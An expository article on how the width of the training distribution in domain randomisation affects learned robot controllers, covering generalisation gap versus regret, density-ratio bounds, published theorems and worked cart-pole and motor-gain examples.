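# How the width of the training distribution affects learned controllers at test time

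## What a learned controller is trained on, and what counts as a narrower test

A learned controller, or policy, is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what a machine senses to the commands it sends. Engineers train most robot controllers in simulation, because learning by trial and error takes more trials than a real machine can easily withstand and the early attempts can be dangerous. Because no simulator matches the real machine exactly, engineers seldom train on just one simulated version of it. They change the simulated machine's mass, friction, motor strength and starting position at random from trial to trial, and expect a controller that can handle all the variants to handle the real machine too.

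Someone has to choose how widely to spread those random draws before training starts. If the spread is too small, the real machine may differ from everything in the controller's training, but a large spread gives the controller more to learn and may make it worse on an ordinary machine than a controller trained only on ordinary machines. Experiments on this question have given conflicting results, partly because researchers measure different things under the same name.

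### A pole on a cart

The standard toy problem is a pole hinged to a cart on a track. The controller repeatedly pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which each attempt lasts at most 200 time steps and ends early if the pole tips too far.

The state is the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing, all at one instant. The action is the controller's command, here a push to one side or the other. The controller receives a reward of 1 after each step with the pole upright, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the trial, so a perfect trial scores 200. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that run the controller through many trials and adjust the network's weights to make high-return behaviour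 more frequent. The trials run in a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the current state, the action and the physical parameters.

Physical parameters determine how the system responds to a command. In the cart-pole of Packer and colleagues, the pole has a default length of 0.5 and a default mass of 0.1, and the push has a default force of 10, all in the simulator's units. These defaults make up the nominal system, the single best guess at what the machine is like. In the randomised version, the simulator draws a new length between 0.25 and 0.75, a new mass between 0.05 and 0.5 and a new force between 5 and 15 for every trial. Suppose it also draws the starting angle, up to six degrees either side of upright. The starting state is the position, velocity and posture at the start of a trial. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the simulator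 draws both the physical parameters and the starting states. Its width is how far it spreads around the nominal values, which for pole length is plus or minus 50%.

The four numbers in the state don't include the pole's length. A static controller acts only on the current state, so it must treat a short pole and a long one identically when those four numbers are the same. An adaptive controller also uses measured parameters or its recent history, such as how quickly the pole tipped after the last few pushes.

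### Training and testing as two averages

Write π for the controller, ξ for the physical parameters and s₀ for the starting state. The expected return on one particular system from one particular start is

$$J(\pi,\xi,s_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s, T is the number of steps, and the expectation runs over whatever randomness remains, such as sensor noise. Training looks for the controller with the highest average of this quantity over the training distribution p:

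$$J_p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(\xi,s_0)\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi,s_0)\big].$$

Testing takes the same average over a different distribution, q, and changes nothing in the controller:

$$J_q(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(\xi,s_0)\sim q}\big[J(\pi,\xi,s_0)\big].$$

Domain randomisation is training on the first average with the physical parameters redrawn at random. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, identifies the average over physical parameters as the key difference from ordinary reinforcement learning. Most practitioners redraw the parameters once per trial. Muratore and colleagues find no rigorous theoretical justification for this, but a good practical one. If a simulator changed the sizes of stacked cubes at every time step, the cubes would separate or sink into one another, and the controller would learn from movements that don't follow from physics.

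The training objective is an average, so each pole counts in proportion to how often the simulator draws it. A controller can do badly on a rare pole with little effect on the objective. How much this affects its test performance depends on the ratio of q to p at that pole.

The test distribution can relate to the training distribution in four ways. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) cover all four in an experiment in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. They trained controllers on distributions of five widths, from the nominal system alone to a range they call extensive, and tested each controller on the same two sets of systems, one close to nominal and one shifted away from it. The table shows their body-mass ranges, as multiples of the nominal mass, alongside the pole example.

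| Relation of test to training | Pole length in training | Pole length in test | Body mass in Hamed and colleagues: training | Body mass: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 1.15 | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| Narrower and inside | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.50 to 1.80 | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| Wider | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.10 to 1.00 | 1.00 only | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| Disjoint | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.85 to 1.15 | 0.70 to 0.85 or 1.15 to 1.30 |

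A narrower test covers only part of the training range and nothing outside it. The extreme case is a single real machine, which has one mass and one friction, even if nobody knows them exactly. Test conditions are out of distribution when the training distribution gave them no probability, or almost none. This includes all of a disjoint test and the parts of a wider test that fall outside the training range. Partial overlap is also common. For example, Hamed and colleagues trained controllers on masses from 0.80 to 1.20, which included some of the shifted systems but not others.

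When several parameters vary, a test can fall within the training range of each one and still lie outside the training distribution. Suppose an engineer trains a controller only on poles that are short and light or long and heavy, then tests it on a long, light one. The pole's length and mass each fall within the trained values, but that combination never occurred in training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this combinatorial interpolation. They distinguish it from ordinary interpolation, where the test lies in the region the training covered, and from extrapolation, where it lies beyond that region. Packer and colleagues mention this kind of pole, very light and long, as harder to balance.

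### The drop from training to test, and the regret

"Gap" can refer to two different quantities. The first, which Kirk and colleagues call the generalisation gap, is a controller's return on the training distribution minus its return on the test distribution, $J_p(\pi)-J_q(\pi)$.

The second compares two controllers on one distribution. Call a controller trained only on the narrow test conditions a specialist, and one trained on a wider range that contains them a generalist. The generalist's regret is what it loses to the best controller for the conditions at hand, which for a test distribution q comes to

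$$\max_{\pi'} J_q(\pi')-J_q(\pi).$$

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Let 40% of the training draws be poles of middling length and mass, which are easy, and the other 60% be awkward ones. The narrow test consists of the middling poles only. Suppose the average returns, out of 200, are these:

| | Middling poles (the narrow test) | Awkward poles | Whole training range |
|---|---|---|---|
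| Generalist | 180 | 130 | 150 |
| Specialist | 195 | 20 | 90 |

The generalist averages 150 steps over its training range and 180 on the narrow test. It scores higher on the test because the test leaves out the awkward poles. Its generalisation gap is therefore minus 30, which looks good on its own. But the specialist scores 195 on the same middling poles, so the generalist's regret is 15 steps. Whether it is worth losing those 15 steps to avoid collapsing on awkward poles depends on whether the machine will ever have to balance one.

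The gap can also be large when there is no regret. If a test contained only the worst poles in the range, the generalist's score might fall from 150 to 100, a gap of 50, with no regret, because the cart cannot push hard enough for any controller to do better. A controller that pushes at random drops the pole almost at once everywhere, so its gap is close to zero but its regret is very large. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about random policies and warn that a test set may be easier or harder than the training set. They recommend judging methods first by test performance and using the gap as a supplement.

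Published figures do not always correspond to either quantity. Packer and colleagues report that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded in 78% of trials when they trained and tested it on default systems, and in 71% when they trained and tested it on randomised ones, averaged over six tasks. Both the controller and the test changed between the two numbers, so the seven-point difference mixes the difficulty of the randomised systems with whatever the controller lost by training on them. To separate the two, we need to know how the controller trained on randomised systems scores on the default system. For that test, Packer and colleagues mention only that training on the randomised range sometimes gave better results than training on the default system itself. They suggest that variation can steady the training enough for the algorithm to find a better controller.

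Regret cannot be negative by definition, so if a generalist beats a specialist, the specialist was badly trained. In practice, nobody has the true maximum in the formula, only the best controller anyone has managed to train, and the comparison means little unless both sides had a fair budget. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, build that condition into a related term, negative transfer. They define it as doing worse than a baseline trained only on the target with the same target budget, whether that budget is demonstrations, interactions, computing or human time.

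The measure of performance can also hide regret. Packer and colleagues report that on the cart-pole, an algorithm called A2C trained on the randomised range kept the pole up for at least 195 of the 200 steps in every test trial on that range. A specialist could not have beaten that success rate, even if it balanced the pole more smoothly.

A specialist for a range of poles is still one controller for many systems. For a stricter standard, researchers compare the generalist on each pole with the best controller for that exact pole. The average of these single-system regrets is at least as large as the regret against the range's specialist. The two standards coincide on a real machine, because it is only one system. The sim-to-real gap is the regret, on that machine, of a controller trained in simulation. Many roboticists use the similar phrase "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulator's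 physics and the machine's. That mismatch causes regret but doesn't measure it, since a large mismatch in a parameter that the task barely depends on may not make the controller perform any worse.

### Domain randomisation and the belief in coverage

Randomised training is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace it to Jakobi and co-workers, who in 1995 added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and achieved what was arguably the first transfer of a controller from simulation to a real robot. The modern form dates from three papers. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a network on rendered hallways with random textures, lighting and furniture, and flew a real quadrotor with it, using no real images in training. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, did the same for an object detector, which located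 real objects on a table to within about 1.5 centimetres. They hoped that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would look to the network like "just another variation". Neither paper randomised masses or friction. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomised both for a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target. They varied 95 parameters, including the mass of every link of the arm, the damping of every joint and the friction of the puck. The simulator held the masses and damping fixed within a trial and redrew the sensor noise and the interval between commands at every step. The controller then worked on the real arm with no further training.

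Sadeghi and Levine argued for wide ranges on the grounds that the more widely the simulator varies, the likelier it is that the real world's properties fall somewhere among the variants. This is a good argument that the real machine will lie inside the range, but it doesn't establish how well the controller will perform there. Researchers often move from the first claim to the second without comment. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) state as background the common belief that if the randomisation covers the target's true dynamics, "the policy will be able to perform in the target domain". Their own method, however, widens the range in stages and stops when a set of value estimates, trained alongside the controller, agree closely enough on data from the target, partly to avoid randomising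 too much.

The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says randomisation can help when the real system falls within or near the trained variations, but a controller trained across widely different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the nominal robot.

Hamed and colleagues directly tested the belief that controllers transfer better when their training range covers the test conditions. They used 18 simulated tasks, including the cart-pole, and three different learning algorithms. On systems close to nominal, narrow randomisation often beat training on the nominal system alone, and widening the range further could reduce the gain. The two widest training ranges contained every shifted test condition, but they did not consistently give the best results on the shifted systems. In one task, spinning an object with a simulated finger, controllers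 trained on the narrow range performed strongly on shifted systems entirely outside it. Hamed and colleagues conclude that covering the test distribution is not sufficient for better transfer. They suggest that a wider range makes the learning problem harder and leaves less experience in any one region, but their experiments do not separate these two causes. They also report only the best of several training runs for each setting, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference between widths is due to chance in training.

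## Why a test inside the training range can still go badly

Hamed and colleagues found that covering the test conditions in training is not enough. One reason is that training raises only the average performance over the range, which can be excellent even if the controller does badly on a small part of it. If the test consists of that part, the average is a poor guide to the result. A short calculation gives a limit on how bad the result can be.

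### The density-ratio bound

Write x for one system together with one starting state. The regret of a controller π at x is

$$\rho(x)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',x)-J(\pi,x),$$

which is never negative. Now average it over the test distribution q, then multiply and divide by the training distribution p:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\rho]=\int q(x)\,\rho(x)\,dx=\int \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,\rho(x)\,dx\;\le\;\Big(\max_x\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[\rho].$$

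We can divide by p when the test range lies inside the training range. Replacing q/p with its largest value cannot decrease the integral, because p(x)ρ(x) is never negative. Average test regret is therefore at most the largest value of q/p times average training regret. The same bound applies to regret against a specialist for the whole test range, which is no larger than average test regret.

The calculation would fail for a quantity that can be negative. Suppose middling poles make up 40% of the training draws, and we measure the generalist's loss against a controller that is not the best for each pole. The generalist might lose 15 steps on the middling poles and gain 10 on the rest. Its average loss would be zero, and multiplying zero by any ratio gives zero, so the calculation would miss the 15-step loss.

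For uniform distributions the ratio is easy to work out. Let the simulator draw each of d parameters uniformly from an interval, and let the test draw each one uniformly from a sub-interval 1/r as long. The test box has 1/r^d of the volume, so its density is r^d times higher and the bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\rho]\le r^{d}\,\mathbb{E}_p[\rho].$$

If a test is half as wide as the training range in each of five parameters, only about 3% of the training trials, or 1 in 2⁵ = 32, fall in the test region. A generalist that loses an average of 2 steps out of 200 over its training range could therefore lose an average of up to 64 on the test, if all its losses fell there. With ten parameters, the factor is 1,024 and about 0.1% of the training trials fall in the test region. The same average regret of 2 steps then gives an upper bound of 2,048 steps, which is uninformative because a trial lasts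 only 200.

If the test conditions make up only a small share of the training draws, the controller gets little practice on them, which more computing can fix. They also carry little weight in the average that training optimizes, however long it runs. If the test conditions are 3% of the draws and one controller has to compromise between systems, training will favour performance on the other 97%.

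### Where the bound is loose and where it is exact

The bound has to cover a controller that is perfect everywhere except inside the test region, where it is terrible. Real controllers rarely behave like that. A pole of length 0.56 needs almost the same pushes as one of length 0.55, and a neural network uses the same weights for both, so a trial just outside the test region also improves the controller inside it. The factor r^d also grows with every parameter the engineer randomises, including any that barely affect the task. When r is 2, adding five irrelevant parameters to an existing five raises the factor from 32 to 1,024 without making the control problem any harder. Peng and colleagues randomised 95 parameters. A region half as wide in each would hold about one draw in 4 × 10²⁸, so training would almost certainly never sample it, yet their controller worked on the real arm.

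For one class of smooth problems there is a much milder bound. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and command, plus noise, with a cost that is quadratic in both. The controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and has no memory. They bounded its excess cost on the true system, which is its regret there, by a sum of terms, only one of which depends on the width of the training distribution:

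$$2\,\mathrm{tr}(V H).$$

V is the variance matrix of the training distribution, and H measures how fast the cost on the true system rises when an engineer designs the controller for slightly wrong parameters. If the training distribution is uniform over a box extending w either side of the estimate in each parameter, V has w²/3 along its diagonal, and the term becomes (2w²/3)(h₁ + … + h_d), where the h's are the sensitivities to the separate parameters. Going from five equally sensitive parameters to ten doubles this term, whereas r^d grows from 32 to 1,024. Halving the width divides the term by four. The term depends on the square of the width because the best controller minimizes the cost, and a small change from the minimum raises the cost very little.

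This result holds only close to the true system. The training distribution must be centred on an estimate made from real data and fit inside a region whose diameter is at most 1/256 in the units of the system matrices, and less for systems with a high control cost. The result supports the intuition about neighbouring systems but gives no guarantee for a range of plus or minus 30%.

The density-ratio bound can also be exact. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a case in which the best command on one system is the wrong one on all the others. For a trial of 200 steps, the construction requires 805 systems. At each step the controller picks command A, which earns 0.5 on every system, or command B, which earns 1 on one system and less than 0.25 on the other 804.

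Trying B once loses more than 0.25 on nearly every system. On the last system it reveals something worth at most 100, but that system comes up once in 805 trials, so the average gain is at most about 0.12. The controller with the best average therefore never tries B. It has no regret on 804 systems, but on the last it gets 100 when it could have gotten 200, so its average regret over the training set is 100/805. For a test on the last system alone, the density ratio is 805, and multiplying the two gives exactly 100, the controller's regret on that system. More training wouldn't help, because this controller is already the best possible on average. Memory wouldn't help either, because the controller never tries B and so never gets the information it would need to remember.

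### Drawing one hidden system per trial

Chen and colleagues built a general theory of domain randomisation around this kind of reasoning. They treat the simulator as a set of systems. Each trial runs entirely on one system, drawn uniformly at random and hidden from the controller. The controller can use everything it has seen and done so far in the trial. Training produces the controller with the highest average return over the set. The real machine is in the set, but nobody knows which member it is. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the sim-to-real gap over T steps cannot exceed T.

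For a finite set of M systems, their Theorem 2 bounds the gap by

$$O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^{3}\,T\log(MT)}\right),$$

where O(·) hides a constant factor. D is the diameter: the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other, by the quickest route, in the worst case.

The proof has two parts. Chen and colleagues first write down a controller by hand. It keeps a list of candidate systems, picks the one whose best controller would earn the highest long-run reward, and follows that controller. It removes a candidate from the list when the results differ from the candidate's predictions by more than chance would explain. A wrong candidate that stays on the list does little harm, since its predictions, including the high reward, are roughly correct. Whichever system is the real one, this controller's regret is at most of order D√(MT log(MT)).

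The trained controller differs from the hand-written one, and nobody knows in detail what it does. But it has the best average performance over the M systems, so its average regret is no higher than the hand-written controller's. Each system has probability 1/M, so the density ratio for a test on the real system alone is M. Multiplying the √M in the bound on average regret by M gives the theorem's √(M³).

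Apart from a logarithmic factor, the gap grows only as the square root of T, so the loss per step shrinks as trials get longer. For example, a controller that spends its first few seconds identifying its machine loses little over an hour. If every two systems in the set respond clearly differently to some command in some state, the controller can go to that state and use the command to tell them apart. In that case, Theorem 1 shows that the gap grows only with the cube of the logarithm of T. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) later reduced this to a single logarithm in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, though the factor M³ remains.

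The bound in Theorem 2 is too loose to be useful for short trials. With ten systems and a diameter of 10, and ignoring the constant and the logarithm, it falls below T only when a trial lasts more than 100,000 steps. For a 200-step cart-pole trial, it is about 4,500 steps of regret. The theorem describes how the gap scales, but it can't be used to predict the gap on a particular machine.

Theorem 3 shows that for any controller there is a set of M systems, and a choice of the real one, on which the gap is at least of order √(DMT), provided M is at least 100 and the trial is long enough. The simplest version of the argument uses slot machines. In system i, machine i pays out slightly more often than the rest. If the difference is about √(M/T), the controller needs most of the trial to find the best machine, and by then it has lost about √(MT). This loss comes from not knowing which system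 is the real one, so no method of training in simulation can avoid it. Widening the range so that the set contains four times as many distinguishable systems doubles this lower bound. The upper bound in Theorem 2 is larger by a factor of M√D, and the factor M comes from the density-ratio step. Chen and colleagues don't establish whether a controller trained by domain randomisation ever loses that much on a set meeting their conditions.

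### What widening does when parameters vary continuously

Friction and mass take a continuum of values, so the probability of drawing exactly the real system is zero and the ratio is infinite. Chen and colleagues get round this by counting systems close to the real one. They assume smoothness: for systems near the real one, the trained controller's return changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Theorem 4 then bounds the gap by

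$$O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e\,T\log(T\,\mathcal{N})}}{\Pr(\text{a draw lies within }\varepsilon\text{ of the real system})}+L\varepsilon\right).$$

The numerator is the regret of another hand-written controller. Two measures of how varied the set is, d_e and 𝒩, replace the count M. (The printed proof also needs the best achievable return to vary smoothly near the real system, which the stated assumption doesn't cover. If it does so at the same rate, the last term doubles.)

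The probability in the denominator is where width comes in. Suppose a system counts as close if every parameter is within 5% of the nominal value of the real machine's, and the real machine sits at the centre of a uniform training range. The bound divides by the probability, so it grows by these factors:

| Training width | 2 parameters | 5 parameters | 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
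| ±10% | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| ±20% | 16 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| ±40% | 64 | 32,768 | about 1 billion |

Each doubling of the width multiplies the first term of the bound by 2^d. The numerator may also grow, and cannot shrink, because a wider set is more varied. For a machine at a corner of the range, the bound is worse by another factor of 2^d, because half of the machine's neighbourhood lies outside the range in every parameter. Narrowing the range improves the bound until the edge reaches the real machine's neighbourhood. If the range shrinks until it excludes that neighbourhood entirely, the probability there drops to zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Instead of guessing a narrow range, an engineer can concentrate the draws by fitting the distribution to recordings from the real machine. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, with enough informative data, more than half the probability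 ends up near the true parameters.

A larger ε counts more distant systems as close, which raises the probability and shrinks the factors in the table, but it also increases Lε. If the return varies gently over the entire range, every draw can count as close. The probability is then 1, and the loss from width is at most L times the distance to the far edge. The enormous factors matter when the return varies gently only near the real machine. The case with commands A and B is an extreme example, because no other system there is close to the one that rewards B.

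### What the theorems assume

Chen and colleagues require the real system to be in the set of simulated systems, but no simulator reproduces a real machine exactly. Fickinger and colleagues show that if the next-state probabilities of two systems never differ by more than Δ, the same controller's returns on them differ by at most T²Δ, where T is the number of steps in a trial. For a 200-step trial, this bound is 40,000Δ, which is informative only when Δ is below 0.005.

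The controller needs memory to work out which system it is on. If the same push moves the cart left on one machine and right on another, no controller without memory can be right on both.

The theory also assumes that training finds the controller with the best average performance. In practice, too few trials, poor optimisation and too small a network add to the gap the theory allows. The division by a small probability comes only from the weighting in the average, so it would remain even with unlimited computing.

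A finite diameter means the controller can recover from any mistake. Chen and colleagues show what happens when it can't, using a set of M systems in which the first command determines all later rewards. On each system, a different one of M commands leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the rest lead to no reward. The controller can't know the right command beforehand or try again, so its guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/M, and a wrong guess means no reward for the whole trial. A cart-pole trial that ends when the pole tips also gives no chance to recover, but the problem is milder because the controller usually has some time to learn before the pole falls.

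Finally, the numbers of states and commands must be finite. Chen and colleagues allow them to be extremely large, but a motor voltage anywhere between −10 and 10 can take infinitely many values.

### Bounds for continuous commands

Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* that the condition in Theorem 4 is hard to meet on real robots, because in a continuous space with many parameters, the chance that a uniform draw lands near the real system is exponentially small. Instead of minimizing average regret over the set, they look for the controller whose worst regret on any system in the set is as small as possible.

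When the controller is chosen to minimize worst-case regret, the bound on its regret no longer depends on how often the simulator draws the real system. If some hand-written controller has regret of at most C on every system, then the controller with the smallest worst-case regret also has regret of at most C on every system, including the real one. For linear systems with noisy, incomplete sensing, Hu and colleagues prove a gap of order √(δT) up to logarithms, where δ measures the complexity of the set of systems and grows polynomially with the numbers of states, commands and sensor readings. They also show that no controller can avoid a gap of order √T in the worst case.

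Their result still requires the real system to be in the set and the controller to have a memory. The real system must also be stable without any control, which rules out balancing a pole, since an uncontrolled upright pole falls over. Searching for the worst case at every stage of training is harder than drawing systems at random.

Fujinami and colleagues compared minimising average cost with minimising worst-case regret on linear systems, using real experiments to decide how large the training region should be. When they averaged uniformly over the parameters that were still plausible given the data, the excess cost fell in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of experiments. That is the best possible rate, and the leading term matches, up to a constant, that of a controller designed for the single best estimate. Minimising the worst regret over the same region also gave a 1/N rate,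 but its leading term is larger when a few parameters matter much more than the others. Its guarantee can hold with fewer experiments, however. Averaging therefore has the better bound once data have made the region small, while minimising the worst regret is safer when the region is still wide. Fujinami and colleagues also conjecture that averaging needs fewer experiments than the single best estimate to work reliably. Their simulations support this, but they have not proved it.

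Xu and Tran (2026) write in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, a study of a laboratory cart-pole, that all known bounds for domain randomisation need at least a finite set of commands. Fujinami and colleagues' result is an exception, but only for linear systems and small training regions. Swinging a pole up from hanging is nonlinear and uses a continuous voltage, so neither Fujinami and colleagues' theorem nor Chen and colleagues' applies. Xu and Tran chose their ranges by experiment.

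## The cost of one fixed control law for many physical systems

Even with unlimited trials and perfect training, a static controller usually loses some performance by training on many systems. It sends the same command in a given state regardless of which system it is controlling, but different systems need different commands. Training can only find the compromise with the best average performance, which may be the best choice for almost none of the systems.

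### One gain for many motor strengths

A motor has to bring a cart back to position zero. The cart is at x, the controller sends a command u, and one step later the cart is at

$$x' = x + b\,u,$$

where b is the strength of the motor, a physical parameter that differs from machine to machine. The cost is the squared position after the step, so lower is better. The controller pushes back in proportion to the distance, u = −kx, and the number k is its gain. Substituting gives x' = (1 − bk)x, so a cart that starts at x = 1 has a cost of (1 − bk)².

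If b were known, setting k = 1/b would land the cart exactly on zero. The best possible cost on every machine is therefore zero, so the cost of any gain on a machine is also its regret there.

Now let the simulator draw b uniformly between 1 − w and 1 + w. The controller cannot see b, so it needs one k for the whole range. The mean of b is 1 and the mean of b² is 1 + w²/3, which makes the average cost

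$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-bk)^2\big]=1-2k+k^2\Big(1+\frac{w^2}{3}\Big).$$

The slope with respect to k is zero when

$$k=\frac{1}{1+w^2/3},$$

and the average cost at that gain is w²/(3 + w²).

With w = 0.9, motor strength b ranges from 0.1 to 1.9. The best gain is 0.787, and its average cost is 0.213. This gain is exactly right only for a motor with b = 1.27, not for the nominal motor with b = 1.

Suppose the real machines all have strengths between 0.9 and 1.1. A specialist trained on that range has a gain of 0.997 and an average cost of 0.0033. The generalist's average cost on the same machines is about 0.047, roughly 14 times as high. Of that, 0.045 comes from the generalist's gain being too low for the typical machine, and the rest comes from variation among the test machines.

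The test covers a ninth of the training range, so the density-ratio bound is 9 × 0.213, or about 1.9. This is 40 times the actual value because most of the generalist's losses occur on extreme motors outside the test range.

The table shows how the gain and the costs change with the width.

| Training width w | Best gain | Average cost over the training range | Average cost for b from 0.9 to 1.1 | Cost at b = 1 |
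|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.00001 |
| 0.3 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.0040 | 0.0008 |
| 0.5 | 0.923 | 0.077 | 0.0088 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.860 | 0.140 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.787 | 0.213 | 0.047 | 0.045 |

A training range of ±30% raises the cost on the narrower test by only a fifth, but a range of ±90% raises it severely. With a training range of ±w, the gain is off by about w²/3 on the nominal machine. The cost there rises with the square of that error, so for small w the increase grows roughly as w⁴/9.

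The best gain is a weighted average of the gains that would suit each machine. Each machine's own best gain is 1/b, and

$$k=\frac{\mathbb{E}[b]}{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[b^2\cdot\frac{1}{b}\big]}{\mathbb{E}[b^2]},$$

so each machine has a weight of b². Strong motors count for more because the same error in the gain moves their carts further. A plain average of 1/b over the range from 0.1 to 1.9 would be 1.64, more than twice the best gain.

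The specialist does badly on strong motors. At b = 1.9, its cart overshoots zero and ends up at −0.89, a cost of 0.80, while the generalist's cart ends up at −0.50, a cost of 0.25. If both controllers keep running, the specialist needs 41 steps to get within 1% of the starting distance and the generalist needs 7. On the nominal machine, the specialist needs one step and the generalist three. Over the whole range from 0.1 to 1.9, the specialist's average cost is 0.268 and the generalist's is 0.213. The generalist's average cost is 0.044 higher than the specialist's on the narrower test, and the specialist's is 0.056 higher on the wide one. A controller that measured b, or remembered how far its first command moved the cart, would avoid this tradeoff.

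### What engineers mean by conservative behaviour

Engineers call a controller conservative when it gives up performance on its current machine to avoid bad results on others it might have run on. In the cart example, the gain shrinks as the training distribution widens, so the generalist pushes more gently than the nominal cart needs and takes longer to reach zero. On a drone, the same caution would mean flying more slowly.

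Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, write that wide randomisation destabilises training and tends to produce overly conservative controllers. Unstable training and conservative control are separate problems, although conservative behaviour has a reputation as a side effect of training. The cart's gain of 0.787 comes from a formula, without random sampling or a neural network, so longer training or a larger network would not change it. Yonezawa and colleagues add a learned correction to a conventional controller designed for the nominal system. They expect the learned part to give up less nominal performance because the conventional controller already secures it. In their simulations, the combination performed more consistently than either part alone.

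Caution sometimes requires a larger gain, as in an example from Fujinami and colleagues. The state follows x' = ax + u plus random noise, and the cost of each step is x² + 1000u², so control inputs are penalized heavily. The true a is 1.05, so without control the state grows by 5% per step. An engineer who estimates a at 1.01 and designs for exactly that value gets a gain of 0.042. On the true system, each step then multiplies the state by 1.05 − 0.042, about 1.008, so the state grows without bound and the long-run cost is infinite.

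Suppose the engineer instead averages the cost over values of a drawn uniformly from 0.95 to 1.07, a range centred on the same estimate. With a gain of 0.07 or less, the average is infinite because at least one system in the range is unstable or too close to instability. The table compares the resulting gains, including the one with the smallest worst-case regret over the range. Costs are long-run averages per step, with noise variance 1.

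| Design | Gain | Cost if a is 1.01 | Cost if a is 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the estimate | 0.042 | 43.9 | infinite |
| Average over 0.95 to 1.07 | 0.093 | 60.6 | 114.7 |
| Smallest worst-case regret over 0.95 to 1.07 | 0.101 | 64.5 | 112.7 |
| Best gain for that value of a | | 43.9 | 112.4 |

If the estimate is right, averaging gives a control cost 38% above the minimum. If the true value is 1.05, averaging gives a control cost 2% above that of the best gain, and the engineer avoids a runaway. Averaging raises the gain here because pushing too little is the worse mistake, whereas it lowers the gain for the cart with the uncertain motor because overshooting is worse there.

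Guarding against the worst case does not always produce the most cautious controller either. For the cart with motor strengths from 0.1 to 1.9, a gain of exactly 1 minimizes the worst-case cost, and an engineer who assumes b = 1 would choose the same gain. The worst case is the weakest motor, which barely moves the cart, so lowering the gain would increase the worst-case cost.

### Three ways to design a controller from imperfect data

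Fujinami and colleagues compared these designs for linear systems with quadratic costs, where all three are static gain matrices that multiply the state. An engineer runs N experiments on the real system with random commands and fits the system matrices A and B by least squares. The fit gives an estimate of the parameters and the uncertainty in each direction of parameter space. The uncertainty is based on the Fisher information F, which measures how much information one experiment gives about the parameters.

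The simplest design, called certainty equivalence, treats the estimated parameters as the true ones. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that its excess cost grows only with the square of the parameter error, so it does well once the estimate is good. Umenberger and Schön (2019) point out in *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* that it may not stabilise the true system when the uncertainty is large.

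Robust control guards against the worst case. Fujinami and colleagues construct an ellipsoid, centred on the estimated parameters, that contains the true parameters with high probability. They then choose the gain that minimises the largest regret over the ellipsoid. Most robust designs minimise the largest cost, but Fujinami and colleagues use regret because it simplifies their analysis.

Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over a distribution of systems around the estimate. If a gain fails to stabilise a set of systems with positive probability, this average is infinite. Any acceptable gain must therefore stabilise almost every system in the distribution, so averaging is partly a robust method too.

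### The price of width

Lemma 1 of Fujinami and colleagues bounds the averaged gain's excess cost on the true system by

$$\frac{8\,\mathrm{tr}(HF^{-1})}{N}+2\,\mathrm{tr}(VH)$$

plus a term for the chance of an unlucky estimate and a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/N. V is again the variance of the training distribution and H the sensitivity of the cost to wrong parameters. The first term is the price of an imperfect estimate, which falls as the data accumulate. The second is the price of width, which grows with its square and stays the same however much data the engineer has, unless the engineer narrows the distribution.

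Randomising a parameter adds to the product VH only if the best gain depends on that parameter, because the sensitivity H is otherwise zero. Suppose two parameters have the same variance but sensitivities of 1 and 0.01. Widening the range of the second tenfold multiplies its variance by 100, so it then adds as much to VH as the first does at its original width.

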